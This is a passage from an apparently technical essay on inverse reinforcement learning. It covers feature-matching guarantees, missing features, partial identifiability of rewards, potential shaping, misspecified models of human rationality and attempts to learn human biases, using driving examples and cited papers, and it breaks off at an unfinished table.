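In the driving simulator, one author demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, ranging from polite driving to hitting as many cars as possible. The algorithm qualitatively reproduced all five. The "nasty" demonstrator was in collision 12% of the time and its imitator 13%. They matched less closely in lane use, with the demonstrator spending 47% of the time in the middle lane and the imitator 32%. The experimenters stopped each run at 30 rounds and chose a policy by inspection, so these results depend as much on human judgement as on the convergence test.

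### Doing better than the demonstrator

A bound on the size of the gap between the learner's and the expert's performance limits how much better the learner can do, as well as how much worse. Syed and Schapire write in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that the learner does almost as well as the expert "but also almost as badly". Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, makes the same complaint, that the method reproduces every quirk of the demonstration that a linear function of the features can measure.

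The post also describes a case in which the learner can't match the demonstrator. In a video game, the human sometimes collects a star, which the learner can't do. Collecting stars then distinguishes the human from every policy found so far, so the procedure rewards attempts to collect them, and the learner may score few points in a game it could have played well. This failure is at least visible, because the margin t stays large and an engineer who insists on t ≤ ε will never accept the run.

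Syed and Schapire's remedy, published in 2007, is to treat the problem as a game. An opponent chooses the reward weights, which must be non-negative and add up to 1, and the learner chooses a mixture of policies. The learner wants the largest lead over the demonstrator that it can secure against the worst weights:

v* = max over mixtures of (min over weights of w·(μ − μE))

If the instructor has (6, 3) and the learner can reach (7, 5), then the learner leads by at least 1 whatever the weights. The value v* is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the result is the same if the opponent has to commit to its weights first, and for any fixed weights the best policy does at least as well as the demonstrator. The algorithm's guarantee is

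learner's return ≥ demonstrator's return + v* − ε

The method starts with equal weights on the features. After each round, it shifts weight towards those on which the latest policy trails the demonstrator most, or leads by least. The number of rounds is fixed in advance and grows with ln k, whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound grows with k ln k. The only convergence criterion is therefore completing these rounds, which the proof shows is sufficient.

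Non-negative weights mean that the designers already know which features are good. Syed and Schapire tested this in a simulator where the features encoded that speed is good and that collisions and leaving the road are bad:

| Demonstrations | Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Times off the road per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, indifferent to collisions | Demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
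| | Feature matching | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | Game-theoretic | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Slow, tries to crash | Demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | Feature matching | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | Game-theoretic | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | Game-theoretic | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The game-theoretic learner got the same results after watching the slow, crashing driver as it did with no demonstrations. Its good driving came from the designers' knowledge that crashes are bad. Building that in is sensible, but it assumes that the driver wants to avoid crashes, which the recordings don't establish. Abbeel and Ng's nasty demonstrator was hitting cars on purpose, so a careful car would be a failure for that person. Designers who are unsure of a feature's sign can include both the feature and its negative, but doing this for every feature forces v* to zero and returns the method to imitation.

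### A feature the learner lacks

Both guarantees assume that the features cover everything the reward depends on. Suppose the instructor also cares about leaving room for cyclists, and the learner has no such feature:

| Feature | True weight | Instructor | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping up with traffic | 0.4 | 6 | 5.9 |
| Keeping a safe gap | 0.2 | 3 | 3.1 |
| Room for cyclists (not represented) | 0.4 | 8 | 1 |
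| Expected return | | 6.2 | 3.38 |

The real gap is 2.82, about twenty times the bound. The margin t is still 0.14, because the algorithm computes it from the top two rows.

Abbeel and Ng do allow for this. They write the true reward as w*·φ(s) + e(s), where e(s) is whatever the features miss in state s, and state that performance worsens by at most a constant times the largest absolute value of e. Syed and Schapire's analysis supplies the constant:

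extra loss ≤ 2 × max|e| / (1 − γ)

The missing part of the reward can add or subtract at most max|e| at each step, or max|e| / (1 − γ) over a discounted run. It can help one driver while hurting the other, so the gap between their returns can change by up to twice that amount. With a missing weight of 0.4 and γ = 0.9, this allowance is 2 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 8. The guarantee is therefore weak, since no return in this example can exceed 10.

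Abbeel and Ng call this a "graceful degradation", which is fair when the missing part is small. A missing weight of 0.005 would add only 0.1. But to rely on this, the designers would have to know how much the missing feature matters, and if they knew that, they would probably have included it.

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, turn the example into a theorem. They scale the true weights to length 1 and define the teaching risk ρ as the length of the part that lies in directions the learner can't observe. If the learner matches the demonstrator to within ε on what it does observe, then

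gap in true return < ε/σ + ρ × D

Here σ depends on how much the learner's view shrinks the features it can observe (σ is 1 if some features are missing and the rest are unchanged), and D is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. For the car, the scaled weights are (0.67, 0.33, 0.67), so ρ is 0.67. The feature expectations of the two drivers in the table are 7 apart, so D is at least 7 and ρ × D is at least 4.7. Further training doesn't reduce this term, because it shrinks only ε.

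Their smallest example is a row of five cells with rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The agent starts in a random cell, and the learner observes only whether the agent is in the middle cell. The best policy heads right and then alternates between the last two cells, while its mirror image heads left and alternates between the first two. Both policies visit the middle cell equally often, so the learner can match the demonstrator perfectly, with t = 0, and earn the negative of the demonstrator's return.

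A worse demonstration is safer here. If the teacher goes to the middle and alternates between the third and fourth cells, the learner could make the mistake of alternating between the second and third, which is much less harmful.

Haug and colleagues prove that, under a smoothness condition, whenever ρ is above zero, a truly optimal demonstrator looks suboptimal under every non-zero reward the learner can express. A careless demonstrator might look suboptimal in the same way, so the learner can't tell from this alone whether it is missing features. They propose that the teacher give the learner more features, starting with those that reduce ρ most. This works if the teacher knows the true weights and what the learner can observe.

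### Is good behaviour all one needs?

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm need not recover the true reward. In the worked example, with a tolerance of 0.15, the loop stops when its best mixture is at (5.9, 3.1). The weights it has just computed point from there to the instructor at (6, 3). Scaled to length 1, they are (0.71, −0.71), a reward that punishes keeping a safe gap. Someone who stored this reward and trained a new car on it would get a car that tailgates, even though the existing mixture drives almost exactly like the instructor. This can happen because each round's weights only have to distinguish the demonstrator from the policies found so far. The Arbital post calls them a classifier, a term its author considers less loaded than "reward function".

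The weights in the driving experiments were mostly sensible. For example, the polite driver's reward put a negative weight on collisions. But one demonstrator stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars, and the reward used to produce the chosen imitator put a slightly positive weight on hitting them (0.0094). This may mean little, because the weight is small and the published table omits nine of the fifteen weights, but the theory does not rule out a reward that favours collisions.

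I think matching the demonstrator's behaviour is enough when the features are complete and the returned policy is used only in the environment where it trained. People who want a car that drives like the instructor, on the instructor's roads, have no use for the numbers in its reward function. The theorem is about the policy, and the reward was only a means of finding it. But the guarantee does not cover transfer to other environments, which is the reason for learning a reward in the first place. Abbeel and Ng appeal in their introduction to the idea that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

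Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study learning a reward in one setting in order to use it in another, such as when drivers give demonstrations on a closed test track but the car has to work on city streets. Imitation is enough on the track, but the same actions have different consequences on the streets, so the car needs a reward it can use to work out new behaviour. Any error in that reward carries over to the new task.

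Hao and colleagues show that if the reward is estimated on the track and then used for planning as though it were correct, any error left in the estimate affects the street values in direct proportion. Solving the estimation and planning problems together removes this proportional effect, although other estimation errors remain. Even then, they must first fix a convention for choosing among the rewards that explain the track driving equally well.

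### Imitation error and reward error

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives separate convergence rates for behaviour and reward in a regularised relative of feature matching. It measures imitation error by the KL divergence between the demonstrator's and the learner's distributions over whole trajectories. With n demonstrations, the imitation error above the minimum that the reward class can achieve shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as does the squared error in the reward weights. Earlier bounds for IRL shrank in proportion to 1/√n, so cutting a bound to a tenth now takes 10 times as many demonstrations instead of 100 times as many.

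That sounds like a guarantee that the learner recovers the reward, but the result depends on how one measures reward error. The theorem weights each direction of error by how strongly behaviour responds to it. In the simplest case,

weighted error = h₁ × (error in w₁)² + h₂ × (error in w₂)² + …

Suppose h is 1 for keeping up with traffic and 0.0001 for staying off the pavement, because changing the pavement weight would barely change the instructor's driving. An error of 0.1 in the traffic weight and an error of 10 in the pavement weight then each contribute 0.01 to the weighted squared error. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that this weighted error is equivalent, up to constant factors, to the KL divergence from the best policy in the class. The reward bound is therefore tight only where the demonstrations already constrain behaviour.

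The theorem requires every h to be above zero, so if some change to the reward has no effect on behaviour, the analysis can cover only the directions that do affect it. The learner also converges to the best reward in its class, which may not be the demonstrator's. If the class lacks the cyclist feature, the imitation bound includes a term for the resulting mismatch, and more demonstrations do not reduce that term.

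Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the demonstrator's policy first and then compute a reward from it. They also bound the errors in the policy and the reward separately, and both shrink as data accumulate. But they measure the reward error as the distance to a reward chosen by convention. They choose, from all the rewards that would produce the demonstrator's policy, the one whose square has the smallest average over the situations the demonstrator visits. With unlimited data the error goes to zero, so the learner finds this reward, which may differ from what the demonstrator wanted.

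*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the fastest rates for adversarial imitation. With N demonstrations and K practice episodes, its error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/K + 1/N, so halving the bound takes twice as many of each. Comparable methods for general reward classes needed four times as many. The bound applies to an objective that includes fixed penalties on the reward and the policy, so it isn't directly comparable with bounds on the plain difference in return. Zhou and colleagues note that closing the gap over a class of rewards controls performance on the tasks that class represents. Leaving room for cyclists was not among those tasks, so a faster rate would only have brought the car to its 0.14 sooner.

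## How many different reward functions pass the same test?

Any constant reward, such as zero for everything, makes the driving instructor's behaviour optimal, because it makes all driving optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls this problem "degeneracy" and works out all the rewards that make a given policy optimal.

Excluding constants doesn't shrink the set by much. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* points out that a learner could also assign any positive number to the action the instructor took in each state, and zero to every other action. That reward reproduces the instructor's driving exactly, but it only lists what the instructor did, so it offers no guidance on a road the instructor never drove.

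The rewards that fit the data form the feasible set. If several rewards would remain in it even with unlimited data, the reward is only partially identifiable.

### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a way to decide whether this is a problem. Let f be the function that turns a reward into the data it would generate, given unlimited samples. For demonstrations, f(R) is the policy of a demonstrator whose reward is R. Let g be whatever the engineers want to compute from the reward, such as the best policy in some environment. If the true reward is R\*, a learner that has converged holds some reward R′ with f(R′) = f(R\*), and it could be any reward with that property. The ambiguity is harmless for the purpose g if, for every pair of rewards,

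f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

A restaurant bill that shows only the total is similar. If two dishes come to £30, they could be £15 each, or £20 and £10, so the diners know enough to pay the bill but not to split it by what each person ordered.

Rewards that f maps to the same output predict the data equally well, so no convergence signal computed from those data can distinguish between them.

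### Moving reward along the route

Potential shaping changes when a policy receives its reward but leaves the ranking of whole trips alone. It assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state, and replaces the reward for going from s to s′ with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the instructor drives to the office over a bridge, with γ = 0.9. Give the bridge a potential of 10 and everywhere else a potential of 0:

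| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to bridge | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 |
| Bridge to office | 2 | 2 − 10 = −8 |
| Return for the trip | 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 | 10 + 0.9 × (−8) = 2.8 |

The shaped reward is much higher for reaching the bridge and much lower for leaving it, but the two changes cancel. If home also had a potential, every trip from home would lose that amount, so the trips would still rank the same. As Skalse and colleagues recount, Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the environment.

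The shaped reward can still lead the car to choose the worse route if its planner uses a different discount factor. Suppose a tunnel route returns 2.5, all on the first step. With γ = 0.9, the bridge returns 2.8 under both rewards, so it beats the tunnel. With γ = 0.5, the bridge returns only 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 under the original reward, so the tunnel is better, but the shaped reward gives the bridge 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 6, so the planner still picks the bridge.

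Cao and colleagues study how much of the reward remains undetermined when demonstrators choose at random but favour actions with higher returns, as in maximum-entropy methods. With 100 states and 5 actions, a reward that depends on the state and the action consists of 500 numbers. The five action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only four independent numbers per state, or 400 in total. Cao and colleagues prove that the remaining number for each state can take any value. It represents how good the demonstrator considers that state to be. The demonstrator may favour an action because it gives a high reward now or because it leads to a good state, and the policy alone isn't enough to tell which.

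*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that this happens because such a policy depends only on differences between the actions available in the same state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes this ambiguity as "a fact about the model" and not a quirk of any estimator. Both describe normalisations, which are conventions for picking one reward from the set. Belomestny and colleagues use one such convention. If two runs agree because they follow the same convention, their agreement is not evidence that the convention picked the demonstrator's reward.

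### Moving reward between outcomes

Skalse and colleagues identify another change that a learner can't detect, which they call S′-redistribution. It raises the reward for some outcomes of an action and lowers it for others, keeping the average the same.

Suppose the instructor can take the main road, which is worth 0.5, or a side road. Half the time the side road is empty (outcome B), and half the time it is full of children leaving school (outcome C). Two possible rewards are:

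| | B | C | Side road on average, B 50% likely | Side road on average, B 10% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to the crowd | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Averse to the crowd | 4 | −2 | 1 | −1.4 |

While B has a 50% chance, both rewards make the side road worth 1, so an instructor behaves the same way with either one. Then the school changes its hours and B's chance falls to 10%. The indifferent reward still favours the side road, but the averse reward makes it worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1.4, so the main road is better. If people are averse to the crowd and the learner happened to return the indifferent reward, the car keeps taking the side road through the crowd of children, with a regret of 1.9.

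These are two of infinitely many possibilities. Rewards of x for B and 2 − x for C fit the instructor's driving for any x. With B at 10%, they make the side road worth 1.8 − 0.8x, which can be any number. For example, it is −100 when the reward is 127.25 for B and −125.25 for C.

Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. Wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, one can redistribute the true reward so that each action keeps its average reward in the old environment and has any chosen average in the new one. This requires solving two equations for each state and action, one for each average. A solution always exists because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other. Skalse and colleagues conclude that demonstrations of this kind are too ambiguous to guarantee transfer to another environment.

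The theorem doesn't limit the size of the rewards, though, which matters when the environment changes only slightly. If B's chance falls from 50% to 49%, the side road is worth 1.02 − 0.02x, and the main road becomes better only if x exceeds 26. If the engineers know that no outcome is worth more than 5 or less than −5, the side road stays between 0.92 and 1.08. A limit on the size of rewards therefore protects against small changes, but much less so when an outcome goes from common to rare.

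### What each kind of data leaves open

The following results from Skalse and colleagues assume unlimited data. They also assume that the learner correctly models how people choose, which it rarely does. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator is the noisy expert of Bayesian IRL.

| Data | What remains undetermined | Do the data separate the two school-road rewards? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | Everything except which actions are best, plus most of the reward in states the demonstrator never visits | No |
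| Boltzmann-rational demonstrations | Potential shaping, redistribution, and rewards for steps nobody can reach | No |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and rewards for steps nobody can reach | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Only rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | At least the scale of the reward and, in some environments, everything except its order and sign | Yes |

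Comparisons work well here because each clip shows one outcome. Suppose people choose between a clip of the side road empty and a clip of it crowded, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If they are indifferent to the crowd, they choose the empty road 50% of the time. If they are averse to it, the difference in reward is 6, and they choose the empty road 99.8% of the time. A few dozen comparisons would show whether they are indifferent or averse, but a thousand days of watching the instructor drive at the old odds would not.

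The choice of question therefore matters, because "Which of these two drives was better?" is about outcomes, while "Which road should the car take?" is about averages. At the old odds, the answer to the second question would be the same under both rewards.

Fragments reveal potential shaping as well. A clip that ends on the bridge scores 1 under the original reward and 10 under the shaped one, because the −8 comes later. In principle, comparing a single step with doing nothing reveals that step's reward exactly:

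R = log(P / (1 − P))

where P is the share of people who prefer the step. (This takes the noise level as known and equal to 1.) But large rewards are hard to measure this way. A difference of 6 produces about 25 contrary answers in 10,000, and a difference of 7 produces about 9.

People who never make mistakes give the learner less information, because always preferring the better clip shows the order of the outcomes but not how far apart they are. Rewards of (4, −2) and (2, −2) for B and C both rank the empty side road above the main road and the crowded one below it. At even odds, though, the side road is worth 1 under the first pair and 0 under the second, so the best action differs. Error-free comparisons can therefore leave the best policy undetermined even in the environment they came from.

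Demonstrations can be the better choice when data is limited. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures ambiguity by the volume of reward weights that remain possible. With only five pieces of feedback, all of the same type, demonstrations left the smallest volume, because each one rules out many alternatives, while a comparison rules out only one ordering. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest volume.

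### The same roads at the same odds

Often this ambiguity doesn't matter. The car with the wrong reward for the school road drives well until the odds change. Skalse and colleagues find that, in a fixed environment, noisy comparisons and demonstrations from optimal or Boltzmann-rational experts all contain enough information to compute an optimal policy. In their terms, the many rewards that give the same f also give the same g.

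The result holds only if training finds an optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often fails to find one, so it may be wiser to require that the learned reward rank all policies correctly.

It also fails for demonstrators whose preferences change with time. Most IRL methods assume exponential discounting, in which a reward t steps away has weight γᵗ. Behavioural research suggests that human discounting is closer to hyperbolic, with weight 1/(1 + kt). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym membership, with k = 1. Joining costs 1, exercising costs 16, and the benefits are worth 30. Before joining, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person joins. After joining, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home without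 exercising.

Skalse and Abate prove that if a person discounts non-exponentially, their behaviour doesn't reveal enough about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy, even if the learner knows exactly how the person discounts.

### Ways to shrink the set

A second environment can separate rewards that agree in the first. If the learner also watches the instructor on days when B has a 10% chance, it has two equations:

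0.5B + 0.5C = 1

0.1B + 0.9C = −1.4

The only solution is B = 4 and C = −2. An instructor who chooses with moderate noise would take the side road 62% of the time at the old odds and 13% of the time at the new ones. An instructor indifferent to the crowd would take it 62% of the time on both kinds of day.

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments, or two discount factors, are usually enough to fix the reward up to a constant. With 100 states and 5 actions, there are 500 equations in 200 unknowns, so a unique answer is likely if the actions have sufficiently varied effects. However, their rewards depend only on the state and the action. Skalse and Abate (2024) stress in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this analysis misses ambiguity that appears when the reward also depends on the outcome. The school road needed two sets of odds because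 it had two possible outcomes, so a road with ten would need ten sets.

The engineers may not need to identify the reward fully. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, reports a 2022 proof that the reward will transfer if the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent, even if part of the reward remains unknown.

Environments that are too similar help in theory but hardly at all in practice. If the second set of days had B at 49%, the averse instructor would take the side road 60.8% of the time, compared with 62.2% for the indifferent one. The learner would need nearly 5,000 drives for that gap to reach two standard errors. Cao and colleagues likewise note that when the system of linear equations is poorly conditioned, small errors in the estimated policy become large errors in the reward.

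Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment leaves ambiguity about the reward if another environment allows trajectories to differ in ways that the first does not. For example, if every drive in the training town treats trams the same way, feedback there cannot reveal the weight on trams. Transfer can also work in only one direction. In one pair of small grids, a reward taught in the first grid carried over to the second, but teaching in the second left errors that could appear in the first.

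Their algorithm picks the environments that add the most new constraints, then the most informative feedback within them. They tested it on 50 grid worlds that shared a reward but had different layouts, and held out 10 of them. The algorithm achieved zero regret on the held-out grids, while spreading the same amount of feedback evenly left substantially more, for every type of feedback. In a second set of grids containing lava, random comparisons did worse than letting a person press a stop button, because random pairs of trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched lava.

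The algorithm needed only about 4 to 12 environments on average. But it relied on a teacher who already knew the true reward, so the experiment shows that a few well-chosen environments can be enough, not that people who can't write down their reward would find them. Amin, Jiang and Singh avoid this requirement by using the agent's mistakes to decide when to collect demonstrations. Their agent performs a sequence of tasks for a person and receives a demonstration whenever it surprises the person by acting suboptimally. They aim to minimize these surprises, which is reasonable if each one does little harm.

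Engineers can also shrink the set by assuming that the reward depends only on where the car ends up, so that an empty road is worth the same however the car reached it. Other roads then become informative. If a third road is empty 80% of the time, it is worth 1 to the indifferent instructor and 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 2 = 2.8 to the averse one, and the instructor's choices will show which instructor it is. Without the assumption, the third road could have its own rewards for being empty and crowded, so watching it would add two unknowns and only one equation.

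The assumption has to be true. Skalse and colleagues show that redistribution disappears if the reward can't depend on the outcome of an action, but they warn that this restriction may be unwarranted. A learner with this restriction would store a single number, 1, for taking the side road. That would remove the formal ambiguity, but the car would still drive through the children when the odds changed.

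Using several kinds of data is safer than using one. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources always leaves less ambiguity than either alone if each settles something the other leaves open. For example, returns for whole trajectories rule out redistribution but allow some potential shaping, while the expected return of each action rules out potential shaping but allows redistribution. They add that most sources have similar ambiguities in a fixed environment, so adding more sources doesn't necessarily help.

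Demonstrations from suboptimal drivers can also rule out some reward functions. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines feasible sets for suboptimal experts as well as optimal ones, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses several demonstrators, all suboptimal. Suppose an optimal instructor takes the side road, which shows that it is worth at least 0.5 on average. If the learner also knows that a timid driver who always takes the main road loses at most 0.6, the side road's average worth must be between 0.5 and 1.1. This narrows the average considerably, but it doesn't rule out either school-road reward, since both have an average of 1.

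### Acting while several rewards remain

Sometimes no more data are available and the car still has to choose a road. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts existing methods into three groups. The first group picks an arbitrary reward from the feasible set, with no guarantee that it is the right one. The second minimises the worst regret that any reward in the set could produce, and the third minimises the average regret.

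Suppose B's chance is now 10%. The engineers know only that the side road was worth 1 on average at the old odds and that every outcome is worth between −2 and 4. The side road's average value could now be anywhere from −1.4 to 3.4.

| Rule | Side road | Main road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest worst-case regret | 1.9 | 2.9 | Side road |
| Highest average return | 1 | 0.5 | Side road |
| Highest guaranteed return | −1.4 | 0.5 | Main road |

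The worst-case regret rule sends the car past the school because it counts missing out on a return of 3.4 as a loss. People who knew what outcome C was would probably prefer the rule that maximizes the guaranteed return. The two rules are robust to different errors, so someone has to decide which errors matter most.

Lazzati and Metelli prefer averaging over rewards to worst-case methods, which can be too conservative and hard to compute. Because expected return is linear in the reward, the policy with the lowest average regret is the best policy for the average reward, which they call the centroid. This average depends on which rewards are included and how they are weighted. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1 makes some expert policies more probable than others, so they use a weighting that treats policies equally.

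In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), the same researchers measure how large an error the ambiguity could cause. They define a loss for the intended use of the reward, choose the answer with the smallest worst-case loss over the feasible set, and report that loss along with the answer. In their example, Alice values three objects on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The learner doesn't know these values and has to estimate how much more she would value always steering right than always steering left. The true difference is 0.39.

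After six pieces of feedback, the difference ranges from −0.62 to 1.02 across the feasible rewards. The algorithm returns the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. A method that picked an arbitrary reward from the set could have been wrong by as much as 1.64 and would have given no warning. Because the range includes both negative and positive numbers, the feedback hasn't yet established which policy Alice prefers.

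## What does the learner converge to when its model of people is wrong?

So far, the learner has had a correct model of how people act on their values, so the feasible set has always contained the true reward. If the model is wrong, the set may not contain it.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the problem with two functions. People whose true reward is R\* behave according to g, but the learner assumes that they behave according to f. With unlimited data, it converges to some reward R′ for which

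f(R′) = g(R\*)

The fit is perfect, because under the assumed rule R′ reproduces exactly what people did.

Suppose the bridge to the office is worth 3 on a clear day and −2 in a traffic jam, and the tunnel is always worth 1. Jams occur on 10% of days, so the bridge is worth 2.5 on average. The instructor wrongly believes that jams occur on half of all days, which would lower the bridge's average to 0.5, so he always takes the tunnel. A learner that knows the values of the tunnel and the clear bridge, and assumes that the instructor knows the true odds, must infer that a jam is worth −17 or less (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−17) = 1). A car using this reward also takes the tunnel, with a regret of 1.5 per trip, and makes long detours elsewhere to avoid a small chance of a jam. Watching the instructor take the tunnel more times would not correct the error, because those trips fit the inferred reward equally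 well.

A demonstrator's irrationality does less harm if the learner models it correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares learners that have the correct model of a simulated demonstrator's irrationality with learners that assume the usual noisy rationality. The damage from the wrong assumption was much larger than the differences between kinds of irrationality. In one example, a short-sighted demonstrator walks to a nearby reward without seeing a distant one. The learner assumes that the demonstrator compared the two, and infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

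### Learning the model from the same behaviour

Could the learner work out people's biases and their reward together? Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone is not enough. They call the rule that turns a reward into behaviour a planner, and look for pairs of a planner and a reward that reproduce what a person does. Take an instructor who always stops at red lights:

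| Planner | Reward | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best action | R, which favours stopping | The instructor wants to stop |
| Picks the worst action | −R, which favours driving on | The instructor wants to drive on and always gets it wrong |
| Stops at red whatever the reward | 0 | The instructor has no goal |

All three pairs produce the same action in every possible situation, so any observation has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 between them. Changing the odds on the school road separated two rewards, but no change of environment can separate these pairs. The third row also works with any other reward in place of 0, since its planner ignores the reward. Whatever a machine then does on the person's behalf, its regret is at least half of the largest possible regret under some reward that fits the behaviour.

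Scientists often face several theories that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair, and show that this doesn't help:

1. Take the shortest program for any pair that fits. Applying its planner to its reward gives the person's behaviour, so a few extra lines turn it into a program for the behaviour.
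2. A few more lines turn the behaviour into a planner that always produces it, paired with a reward of 0.
3. The explanation with no goal is therefore at most a few lines longer than the shortest explanation there is.

Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also takes only a few lines, so the second row of the table is about as simple as the first. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the correct pair is much longer than the shortest one, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine. The argument for this conjecture is qualitative and not a proof, but the sign reversal doesn't depend on it.

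One can object that program length depends on the programming language. A language could have a single symbol for the correct pair, but its designer would have to know that pair already. Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem either.

Looking inside a person's head might reveal which reward she has when her behavior fits more than one. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls Bob's bet in poker while holding strong cards. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. The two rewards are exact opposites. Someone who could read her reasoning as a program, and knew what each part stood for, would see whether it uses the cards or Bob's manner. Without that knowledge, an observer could watch how she plays when she knows Bob's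 hand, but interpreting her play would also require assumptions about her rationality.

In practice, learners avoid the reversed pair by assuming that people are more likely to take better actions. This rules out an instructor who always does the opposite of what they want, but it leaves open which of a person's odd choices are mistakes. The assumption can also mislead a learner that is wrong about which options people had. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper who can't evaluate a cheaper product buys the one in the flashy package, and a robot infers that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's feedback ranks worst under the true reward among the options the robot thinks they had, so the robot moves strongly towards the opposite reward.

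### What the replies need

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves reply that a learner needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. No observation could supply these beliefs. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must share such assumptions.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested two ways to learn a person's biases instead of guessing them. It gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner that attributes the missed deadline to a preference for short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can do it again.

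Their first method trains a neural network to imitate the person's planning on tasks where the person's reward is known, then holds the network fixed and infers the rewards for other tasks. The second method assumes the person is close to optimal. It trains the network to plan like an optimal agent, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

They tried both on 12 simulated demonstrators in small grid worlds. Some demonstrators were optimal, and others were short-sighted, overconfident or noisy. The table gives the share of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner earned when it planned using the inferred reward. The last column gives the share of an optimal demonstrator's actions that the learned planner and reward predicted after the walls had moved.

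| Method | True reward, average of 12 demonstrators | True reward, optimal demonstrator | Actions predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal person | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assume a Boltzmann-rational person | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Start near optimal, then learn both | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learn both from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

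The last method has no normative assumption. It predicted actions best in layouts it had never seen, while its reward was almost worthless. An engineer who chose between these methods by held-out predictions would have picked the only one that failed. In the other direction, an exact planner in place of the neural network earned 98.1% of the maximum reward with the optimal demonstrator but predicted only 25.7% of the actions. (Several actions are often equally good, which makes them hard to predict.)

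Both assumptions are demanding. The first method used 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards to infer the rewards behind 1,000 others, and it works only if people have the same biases in both sets. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. The second method works only for people who are already good at the task. The gap between 98.1% and about 87% is also larger than the loss from many of the biases, so the neural planner's losses roughly cancelled its gains.

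More recent work relaxes particular assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that a person's policy stays fixed, so the person being observed can still be learning the task. For RLHF, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets the assumed level of rationality vary with the response a person is judging, whereas earlier methods used one level throughout or one per scenario.

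### Which errors are harmless?

A model of people will never be exactly right, so the engineers need to know which errors matter. Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper answers this for the three standard models of a demonstrator, given unlimited data:

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
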